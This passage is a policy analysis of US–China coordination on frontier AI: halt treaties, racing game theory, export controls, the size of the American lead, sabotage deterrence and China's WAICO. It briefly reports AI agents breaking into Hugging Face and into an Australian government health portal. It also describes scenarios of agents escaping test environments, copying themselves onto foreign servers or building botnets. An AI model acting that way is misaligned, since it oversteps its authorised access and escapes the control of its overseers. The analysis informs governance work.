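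The later draft gives provisional numbers for some of these questions but no precise test for ending a halt. It suggests waiting until researchers have spent years successfully solving control problems. Meanwhile, they could study weaker systems, but they would still have to judge whether their methods would work on a superintelligence that nobody had built.

### Whether racing serves a state's own interest

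MIRI's case rests mainly on a danger to everyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing, which they define as making AI policy chiefly to reach AGI before anyone else, is a mistake even for a government that cares only about its own country. Supporters of racing assume that AGI is feasible soon and that a rival is racing or will race. They also expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate every other state, and believe that national security depends on who gains it.

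Supporters of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. The paper starts with that game and changes one payoff at each step. The table shows one country's payoffs.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view of the race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Adding the dangers of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting that victory brings domination | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
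| Adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

AI poses dangers beyond loss of control, and these remain even if engineers succeed in making it do what its operators intend. Whoever controls obedient AGI could use it to seize power, and a rival that fears domination might attack first. AI could also help a military locate a nuclear-armed rival's missiles and submarines, giving that rival reason to fear losing its weapons before it can use them.

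Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning an AI race would let a country dominate its rivals, because a country slightly behind the leader may still be able to defend itself. It might also steal the leader's model or sabotage the leader's data centres. A leader could pull far ahead if its AI rapidly improved itself, but such rapid improvement would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems.

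Neither of these points is enough to make restraint the better choice. In the third row, racing does as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt about its rival should still race. The conclusion depends on the final step, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. This creates an assurance game, in which restraint is better if the chance that the rival holds back exceeds 1/3. The authors warn readers to trust only the order of the payoffs, so the exact threshold means little. More importantly, the rise to 5 assumes that cooperation would bring substantial benefits, and a government that expects China to cheat will not accept that assumption.

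They also argue that restraint makes a rival less likely to race, because racing convinces the rival that it must race too. In 2025 they saw no AGI race under way, citing low government investment and the free movement of researchers between laboratories and countries. That view looked weaker by July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of AI companies wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone. But the employees know more about competition between companies than about Beijing's intentions.

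The paper takes no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, which is the case that most worries supporters of an American lead. It also sets aside the possibility that extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival. If a race between the two countries scored below 0, holding back would be better even against a rival that raced.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

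The employees made that statement in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among them. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reported that by the next day the total had reached 1,224 and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

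The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated development means AI systems doing AI research, which the leading companies believe may be close. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as a way to slow development if that ever becomes necessary. The Decoder noted that the letter didn't call for a stop or a pause, and that its signatories disagreed among themselves.

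In Barnett and Scher's terms, the employees want something like an Off Switch but have not decided on a halt. A 2025 statement with over 50,000 signatures went much further. As quoted by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, it called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. The 2026 letter does not call for such a ban, set a limit on computing power, or include a condition that would trigger a slowdown.

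Scher and colleagues think it is dangerous to delay imposing limits. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, a ban on training larger models is no longer enough, because the model's owner can use it to find more efficient methods. Inspectors would then have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them, which is more intrusive and may not be feasible. MIRI wrote its draft assuming that 2025 models had not reached this point. If the companies are right about automated research, the draft's controls may soon be too weak.

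### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the political will does not exist. Scher and colleagues agree, but they expect leaders to act once they understand the danger, and want a treaty ready when they do. Events in 2026 give that expectation some support. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged companies to pace development together. But the lawmakers addressed companies, neither they nor Altman called for a treaty to halt AI, and none of this is evidence of political will in Beijing.

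Another objection is that enforcement would concentrate too much power. Governments would track researchers and supervise every large cluster of chips, and the United States and China could amend the treaty for all its members. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. They propose limiting abuse through narrow legal powers, openness and oversight by several countries. Their argument is strongest if developers learn to control superintelligence, which MIRI doubts will happen in time. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off would compare the new surveillance with ordinary life today, and could reasonably find the treaty worse.

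A halt would also delay the benefits of stronger AI, perhaps for decades. MIRI replies that people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones, and that the technical body could exempt safe projects in fields such as medicine from the training limit. But stronger general-purpose systems might find cures that these alternatives would miss. Suppose a twenty-year halt delays treatments that would have saved 10 million lives a year, so 200 million more people die. Counting only the 8 billion or so people alive today, the halt would on average save more lives than are lost to the delay if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points. MIRI thinks the reduction would be far larger, but someone who puts the total risk at 1 per cent would reject the halt on these numbers.

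## The case for securing the American lead first

A treaty to halt AI development would need China's signature and then its good faith for many years. Many American officials and some AI executives don't want to rely on either. They want the United States to stay well ahead and to cooperate with China only where doing so doesn't threaten that lead.

A lead gives a company time to test a model and fix its faults before release. A company whose nearest rival is nine months behind can spend three months on this work and still release first, but if the rival is two weeks behind, it would have to cut the tests short or lose its place. Supporters of a lead answer Dafoe's question about margins by saying that close races are the dangerous ones. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk in February 2025 that worrying about a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed",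 because he was thinking of a race between equals.

A lead would also keep decisive power from the Chinese government. Amodei predicts that Chinese projects would risk the loss of control that American companies are trying to prevent, and that if they avoided it, China could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. The education writer Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that a better model is not enough, because drones also require minerals, factories and trained units. His objection is weaker for cyberattacks, where a better model may be most of what an attacker needs.

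Supporters also expect a lead to give leverage in negotiations. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in May that the talks were possible "because we are in the lead". The record does little to support him, since the United States had a more comfortable lead in May 2024, when the Geneva talks failed, than in September 2026, when the two governments agreed on an incident channel. The accidents of summer 2026 may explain the difference, but a bigger lead does not guarantee a better agreement.

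### The Trump administration's version

The administration sees losing the race as the main danger, a view Treasury Secretary Bessent expressed in June (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In his speech of 10 November, Bessent defended the new dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstanding but said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. He has also opposed calls to slow development because "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, quoted in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

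Bessent's cooperation and Trump's refusal to slow down are consistent as long as safety measures, such as alerting Beijing or exchanging testing methods, don't delay AI development. But by refusing to slow down, the administration gives up the most important safety benefit of a lead, which is the time it provides. Its case for securing the lead first then depends on leverage and on denying power to China.

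### Amodei's slower frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to use the American lead to train models more slowly, though not to stop. He wrote the essay in September because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk.

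His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic has promised to do this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law makes some such agreements difficult without government support.
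3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition for China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Until there is an agreement with China, Amodei would let democracies slow down by no more than their lead, so he wants that lead to be "as large as possible". According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he asks governments to withhold advanced chips from China, stop smuggling and prevent Chinese companies from copying American models.

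In a second essay, on 30 November, he described what Anthropic itself had done. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company also bars any new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop later ones for 14 days, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If all research stopped during a 90-day wait, each generation of models would use up a third of a nine-month lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because people and older models could continue the research.

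Anthropic would profit from rules that hold back its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check Amodei's claims about China against other evidence. The delay in training, however, puts the company at some disadvantage. The blogger Zvi makes the more basic criticism, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and so pushes others to race.

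### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that either country could turn a lead into domination, because its rival would sabotage the attempt. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time.

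The threatened state starts by spying on its rival's project. It can then secretly corrupt training runs, launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the site. If both governments expect this, neither gains by trying for domination. The three authors think that this stand-off already exists, and they oppose a crash American programme to build superintelligence because China would notice it and respond. They also want to keep advanced chips from hostile actors and to make more of them in the United States. So they favour American strength, but their theory implies a limit to how far ahead the country can safely get.

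Sabotage is worthwhile for the threatened state when *usD* > *R*, where *u* is the state's estimate of the chance that the project would let its rival dominate it, *s* is the chance that sabotage would prevent this, *D* is the loss from domination and *R* is the expected loss from retaliation. If *D* is 100, *R* is 20 and *s* is one half, the state sabotages the project only when *u* exceeds 40 per cent.

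Three conditions follow. The state must be able to see how far the project has progressed, or *u* will stay low until it is too late. The project must depend on large, vulnerable sites, since bombing a data centre does not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere. And the attack must not lead to a wider war, which is why Hendrycks and his co-authors want data centres away from cities and a ladder of responses that both sides understand in advance.

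Visibility is probably the hardest condition to meet. As The New Indian Express points out in its criticism of Amodei's speed limit, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. A government might also overestimate *u* and attack an ordinary commercial project.

### What the export controls bar

Amodei, the administration and the sabotage theorists all rely on export controls. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor the United States can control in whether China closes the gap.

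The present controls date from October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced chips, the machines that make them and equipment for supercomputers. The United States had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls* quotes Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, as saying this was no longer enough for certain technologies. A year later BIS extended the controls to less powerful chips and more types of machine. It also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop goods from reaching China through third parties, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

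The Trump administration has kept the controls on the most advanced chips but loosened them for Nvidia's H200. In May 2026, press reports said the administration had cleared sales to several large Chinese technology companies. By September, NDTV reported that Beijing was avoiding the chip to develop its own industry.

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one in Malaysia. BIS released a rule on 16 November 2026 that is meant to stop this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same limit applies to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard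 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Going by MIRI's figures for hidden clusters, 750 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 16 days and could match DeepSeek-V3's training compute in under seven weeks, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than four years. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to train an older class of model, like DeepSeek-V3. It could also rent from several centres, as long as they are not linked to share the work.

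Other provisions deal with intermediaries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule covers customers who train models for Chinese companies. Data centres that already provide more than the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and reports monthly. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) gives a concrete reason for the worry about these countries, describing suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power in Southeast Asia, diverted Nvidia chips to China.

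The rule may not survive a court challenge. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it had asked Congress for a law giving it power over such rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also infers a split within the government from BIS's announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it to issue the rule.

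### Accusations of copying

Chip controls do not stop a developer from learning from a finished American model. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models, but American developers and officials accuse Chinese companies of doing it with American models, without permission and on an industrial scale.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* summarises Anthropic's figures on Chinese campaigns to copy its Claude models. In February Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude in these campaigns, about 13 million of them from the developer MiniMax. In September it attributed 151 million more to Alibaba. It also claimed that another developer, Moonshot AI, had passed nearly 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own. China calls the recent accusations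 groundless. Most of the numbers come from the records of Anthropic, a competitor, and they don't measure how much the Chinese models improved.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this and other defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects copiers to find ways around them. Programming ability will be especially hard to protect because customers have to see the code a model writes and the steps it takes. A Chinese developer can test that code and train on whatever works.

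### How large the lead is

The research group Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, judging by public release dates. ChinaTalk adds two months to that gap, because American companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Amodei says the gap is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

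Estimates of computing power vary more, partly because they compare different things. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, compares each country's leading laboratories and includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It calculates that the American advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, which distillation reduces by about 6.5 months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) compares the national totals and also one leading laboratory on each side. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* adds up all operations in each country. The last column below converts each ratio into months at IFP's rate, assuming that every doubling of computing power adds 3.25 months to the lead.

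| Source | What it compares | American advantage | Lead without copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | Leading laboratories together | 16 times | 13 months |
| Astral Codex Ten | All computing power | 10 times | 11 months |
| Parrack | All AI computing power | 9 times | 10 months |
| Parrack | One leading laboratory on each side | 3.5 times | 6 months |

With copying included, IFP's estimate implies a lead of 6.5 months, close to what Epoch observes. The ratio of 3.5 would imply a shorter lead than Epoch observes even without copying, so either that ratio is too low or American laboratories have advantages besides chips, such as better research staff.

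### Whether the lead can pay for safety

A lead of seven to nine months is shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants. According to the blog gu-log (2026), Anthropic believes that closing the gaps in the controls could preserve a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

Slowing down may shrink the American lead less than these numbers would imply. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream, because they save effort by copying models, adopting proven methods and buying training data after its price has fallen. If American companies held each new model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have no new American models to copy in the meantime, and the real gap might hardly change. The delay would give time to test a model before the public uses it, but it would not help with a model that is already dangerous inside the company, where it may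 be helping to build its successor.

Limiting the computing power used for research would address that danger. At IFP's rate, American laboratories that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months of their lead. Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times its rival's computing power does research only about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The larger laboratory could therefore match its rival's speed with about 29 per cent of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. But if the Chinese government made four equal laboratories pool their chips, together they would have slightly more computing power than the American one.

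China could eliminate the American lead by stealing models, since a stolen model would be as capable there as in the United States. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND study in arguing that the leading laboratories are not on course to keep out a state's spies. He sees this as another reason to slow down, since the laboratories could use the time to improve their security.

On present evidence, the United States could probably test each generation of models for a few extra months without China's agreement and still keep its lead. A slowdown of a year or two would require either a much larger lead or Chinese restraint.

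### Self-reliance, retaliation and trust

Critics say that the controls push China to build its own chip industry, destroying the advantage they were meant to protect. Xi is spending heavily to make the country self-sufficient, and Chinese models have closed part of the gap despite the restrictions. Supporters can answer that China is still behind in making chips. Beijing also avoided the H200 even when Washington was willing to sell it, which suggests that selling more chips would no longer help. But this doesn't show what Beijing would have done if the controls had never begun.

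China can also retaliate. It restricts exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and has used these restrictions to make Trump retreat on tariffs and to block a wider sanctions rule. American data centres also depend on Chinese components. The administration has therefore been cautious, and as of September had not sanctioned any Chinese company for copying.

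The damage to trust is harder to measure. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told NDTV that dialogue on sensitive technical matters first requires mutual political trust, and that China would like the controls removed. Yet Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI in Shenzhen despite the November rule, so controls seem compatible with modest agreements. Nobody has tested whether China would accept inspections, or limits on its own training, from a country that is withholding chips.

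A larger lead could provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to AGI, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. A moderate lead would worry them less but leave less time for testing.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute have built a mathematical model of the race, as The New Indian Express describes it. In the case that most resembles Amodei's, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to catch up. In the model, the sprint ends when the country behind comes to expect greater harm to itself from a catastrophe, but not when its supply of chips is cut.

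## How Chinese officials and experts see coordination

Most of the proposals behind the first three views were written by Americans and are mainly about how to persuade, bind or outrun China. Chinese officials start with the questions of who will be able to use AI and who will write its rules, and they treat safety as part of those questions.

Official and independent opinion are hard to separate in China. Xi Jinping, the ministries and the state media give the government's position. Institutes with links to ministries can propose ideas that the government has not adopted. University scholars can criticise more freely, though their universities also belong to the state. The scholars' articles are weaker evidence of policy than ministry statements but usually contain more detail.

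### Development and security together

Chinese policy pairs the development of AI with *anquan*, a word that covers both safety from accidents and security against enemies. The government does not accept that a country must give up development to get *anquan*, or the reverse. This makes it difficult for Beijing to endorse a halt like the one MIRI proposes.

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for tests that match a system's level of risk and for people to keep control of AI. It also affirms every country's equal right to develop and use AI, regardless of size or political system, and opposes exclusive blocs and unilateral measures that disrupt supply chains. The objection to unilateral measures is plainly aimed at American export controls. China followed the initiative with a plan for training and capacity-building in 2024 and a Global AI Governance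 Action Plan in 2025.

Safety was one of the four main themes of Xi's speech to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, as Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xi asked countries to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to keep AI under human control. These aims fit well with an incident channel, but they are general, and Xi did not attach a threshold to any of them.

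Beijing wants coordination to happen mainly at the United Nations, where every state has one vote in the General Assembly and developing countries are the majority. Washington is less willing to work through the UN. The United States strongly objected when the Assembly voted overwhelmingly in February 2026 to approve a 40-member scientific panel on AI, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

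A July 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) limits the panel and the accompanying Global Dialogue on AI Governance to non-military AI. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) writes that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. Beijing therefore still needs direct talks with Washington on military AI and on accidents between the two countries. In *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, a report for the state broadcaster CCTV, Chen (陈) (2026) called the September agreement on an incident channel an important breakthrough and compared it with the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up in 1963.

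### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's largest institutional project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but it is not part of the UN (Caixin Global, *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations*, 2026).

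The first signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia, but not the United States or any member of the European Union. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). By November there were 38 founding members. China's legislature ratified the agreement that month, and the Foreign Ministry said China was the first country to do so, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The agreement takes effect once three countries ratify it. Russia's government has also accepted it and instructed its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*, so one more country could be enough.

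Magliveras has gone through the agreement article by article. WAICO has four purposes:

1. Develop AI that puts people first and is available to all.
2. Widen international cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment.
3. Narrow the gap between countries that have AI technology and those that lack it.
4. Deal jointly with AI's risks.

WAICO is meant to match countries that need AI services with countries that can supply them, train people, align technical standards and governance rules, and support open-source development. Its remit is limited to civilian AI. None of the functions that Magliveras lists allows it to inspect a laboratory, demand information from a company or punish a member. In Dafoe's terms, it resembles the weakest kind of agency, one that sets standards, though it also has a development programme.

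A Council of all members makes decisions, and a Secretariat supports it. The Council tries to reach consensus and, if that fails, decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend. The table shows how few votes could pass a decision if only that minimum attended and everyone present voted.

| Members | Minimum attendance | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
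| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

(Magliveras puts the figure for 29 members at 13, just short of two-thirds of 20.) China has no veto under these rules. But if only three countries had ratified, two of them could run the organisation, which Magliveras warns would then be little more than a bilateral arrangement.

Members pay annual contributions according to their class, on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. WAICO can also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves, and earn revenue from joint projects. At the launch, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, according to Policy Circle's *China’s AI strategy is built for the world beyond America*. For countries such as Lesotho or Laos, these places are probably a better reason to join than any rule on frontier models.

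### Liu Chong's shared vocabulary

Liu Chong works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with links to the Ministry of State Security. He made his proposal at the end of September, days after the two governments agreed on the incident channel. The journalist Choi (최) summarised it in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, based on an account in the South China Morning Post.

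Liu wants the two countries to agree on definitions before they agree on rules. He wants them to settle three questions: how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous autonomy, which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident, and at what point growing risk should lead a developer to slow or stop training. The third question is close to the American argument about pacing. Neither country would have to adopt the other's industrial policy or hand over core technology, and Liu thinks this minimal cooperation should continue even if the technological rivalry gets worse.

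He doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between safe and dangerous AI while the technology is changing so fast. He proposes a system that adjusts the response as the risk changes, instead of fixed red lines. For example, an agent that strays outside its test environment but does no damage might lead only to a routine notice, while one that copies itself onto foreign servers might require an urgent call and a pause in training.

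A graded scale is easier to update than a fixed treaty limit like MIRI's, but it is also easier to manipulate. A government whose company has caused an accident can argue that the accident belongs one level lower, whereas a breach of a fixed limit is harder to excuse. Dafoe thought that cooperation depends partly on a shared idea of compliance that each side can check quickly. Liu's common terms would help the two sides agree on what compliance means, but his graded responses would make compliance harder to check quickly.

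Liu also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because many of the most advanced American models are closed to outsiders. The request is reasonable, since OpenAI took until August to notice that one of its agents had entered an Australian government health portal in June, and told Australia only on 10 September, according to Chen. But an agreement on incidents would have to cover Chinese companies equally, because open weights reveal little about what a Chinese company saw in its own tests before release. Liu also proposes turning mature safety tools into public goods that any country could use for defence.

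In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, his colleague Li Yan (李), who directs CICIR's research on technology and cybersecurity, focuses more on the terms of the rivalry. Li wants the two countries to notify each other of major incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together. They could also learn from each other's rules, since China has experience regulating algorithms and synthetic content and the United States has experience deploying frontier models securely. Li thinks countries should compete by innovating rather than by cutting off a rival's supplies, that military uses should have limits, and that multilateral rules should cap the intensity of the competition or set red lines for it. Because these red lines apply to how states compete, they don't conflict with Liu's doubts about red lines for what AI may do. Li says progress depends on whether Washington gives up zero-sum thinking, and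 asks for no similar change from Beijing.

### Tsinghua's criticism of both governments

Xiao Qian is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). On 3 September, three weeks before the two presidents met in Washington, Xiao wrote that both sides were contradicting themselves. In Xiao's view, the American government wanted to talk about shared dangers but treated Chinese progress in AI as a strategic threat and kept adding sanctions and controls. Beijing asked for serious technical talks but had not published a clear agenda or specific objectives for them, so the United States was supplying most of the agenda.

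This is unusually direct criticism from a scholar at a leading state university. It matters because American negotiators cannot tell which Chinese requests are essential if Beijing does not publish any. The September agreement only partly addresses the complaint, because the two sides agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, which is too broad a subject to serve as an agenda.

Xiao groups proposals for US–China cooperation under the three risk categories of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment by experts from many countries. To prevent misuse, the two governments could name kinds of critical infrastructure that neither should attack and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber operations. To deal with malfunctions, a joint technical group could meet regularly to discuss testing, incident reporting and release practices. For wider effects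 on society, Xiao recommends work on child protection, jobs and education, which may be the least politically sensitive topics. This work might build goodwill, but it would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

Xiao would start with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and make the arrangement more formal over time. Each government would also have to connect its contact with people in companies and universities, who know the most about frontier AI but have no authority to manage a crisis.

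Xiao also advises both countries not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, though the November chip rule did not prevent the understanding in Shenzhen.

### A framework centred on the United Nations

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) is the fullest plan in this group. It comes from the AI safety programme of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge, led the work. All 14 members of the writing group belong to organisations in China. The listed experts and contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax and academics from Britain, Germany and Brazil, but some of them only sent comments, so being listed does not show that someone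 endorses every proposal.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want a global system with the UN at its centre. It would have to prepare for major dangers, give developing countries a real share in AI and in decisions about it, make clear who is responsible for what, and keep working despite geopolitical disputes. They look for parts of the design in other fields:

| Existing body | What AI governance could borrow |
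|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Inspections, combined with technical help |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Regular scientific assessments that inform policy |
| World Trade Organization | Binding settlement of disputes |
| World Health Organization | Legal duties to report outbreaks and trace their sources |

These powers go well beyond WAICO's. An AI agency with inspection powers would enter both Chinese and American laboratories, and neither government has offered such access.

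To show the urgency, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The count comes from a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and includes privacy breaches and failures of transparency as well as security problems. The rise is good evidence that AI causes more trouble as more people use it, but it provides little evidence about the risk of a catastrophe.

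They also criticise export controls, writing that measures "under the guise of 'technology control'" have not stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. They cite publications from two American think tanks, RAND and Brookings, to support this.

### Whether Beijing mainly wants influence

*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Audrye Wong and Ryan Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that China's initiatives bring it political and reputational gains, help Chinese companies export their models and raise costs for American companies. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) argues that Beijing is moving from infrastructure and technical standards to a broader effort to remake the norms and institutions of AI governance. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-expression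 group ARTICLE 19 expects WAICO to normalise China's state-centred approach to the internet, as members learn it in Shanghai and then support it elsewhere.

WAICO's design fits this account well. China based the organization in Shanghai and outside the UN, despite saying the UN should lead. WAICO's support for open-source development suits Chinese companies that release open-weight models. A body meant chiefly to prevent a catastrophe would need the United States, the other country that builds the most capable systems, and some way to check what members do, but WAICO has neither.

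There is also evidence on the other side. Membership is open to every state, and the voting rules would allow the other members to outvote China. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and later called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. Developing countries also have a real grievance. They have far too little representation in AI governance, according to Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), and Guterres said much the same when he asked for every nation to have a seat at the table.

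Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, thinks WAICO mostly brings together under one name AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. If so, influence would come more from Chinese models and equipment in daily use than from documents. She adds that WAICO could improve safety if it led to stricter tests of Chinese models, since studies have found some of them easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones.

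Influence and development together explain WAICO better than concern about catastrophe does. Beijing's interest in safety may still be sincere, because a government can want both, and WAICO is not where it would deal with the United States. A better test of Beijing's motives is whether it accepts duties that could hurt its interests, such as promptly reporting an embarrassing accident at a Chinese company. The incident channel gives it a chance to do so. China's domestic rules and its companies' practices are also evidence of its motives.

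### Whether safety talk is a pretext for containment

Chinese officials and scholars usually object to American export controls and sanctions, which Beijing calls an attempt to preserve American technological hegemony. They less often claim that Americans invoke AI safety to hold China back. According to Xiao, China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of double standards after Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the idea of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. Li objects to treating too many matters as questions of security but welcomes American offers to talk about risk.

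Some American behaviour supports the suspicion that the US uses safety to hold China back. Amodei's plan to slow frontier AI development relies on chip controls, which would also help his company. To Beijing, such a plan looks like a request for China to stay behind in the name of safety. Xiao also notes that Washington has used cybersecurity to justify restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and power equipment. But China has done something similar. Its national vulnerability database announced that it had found a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally.

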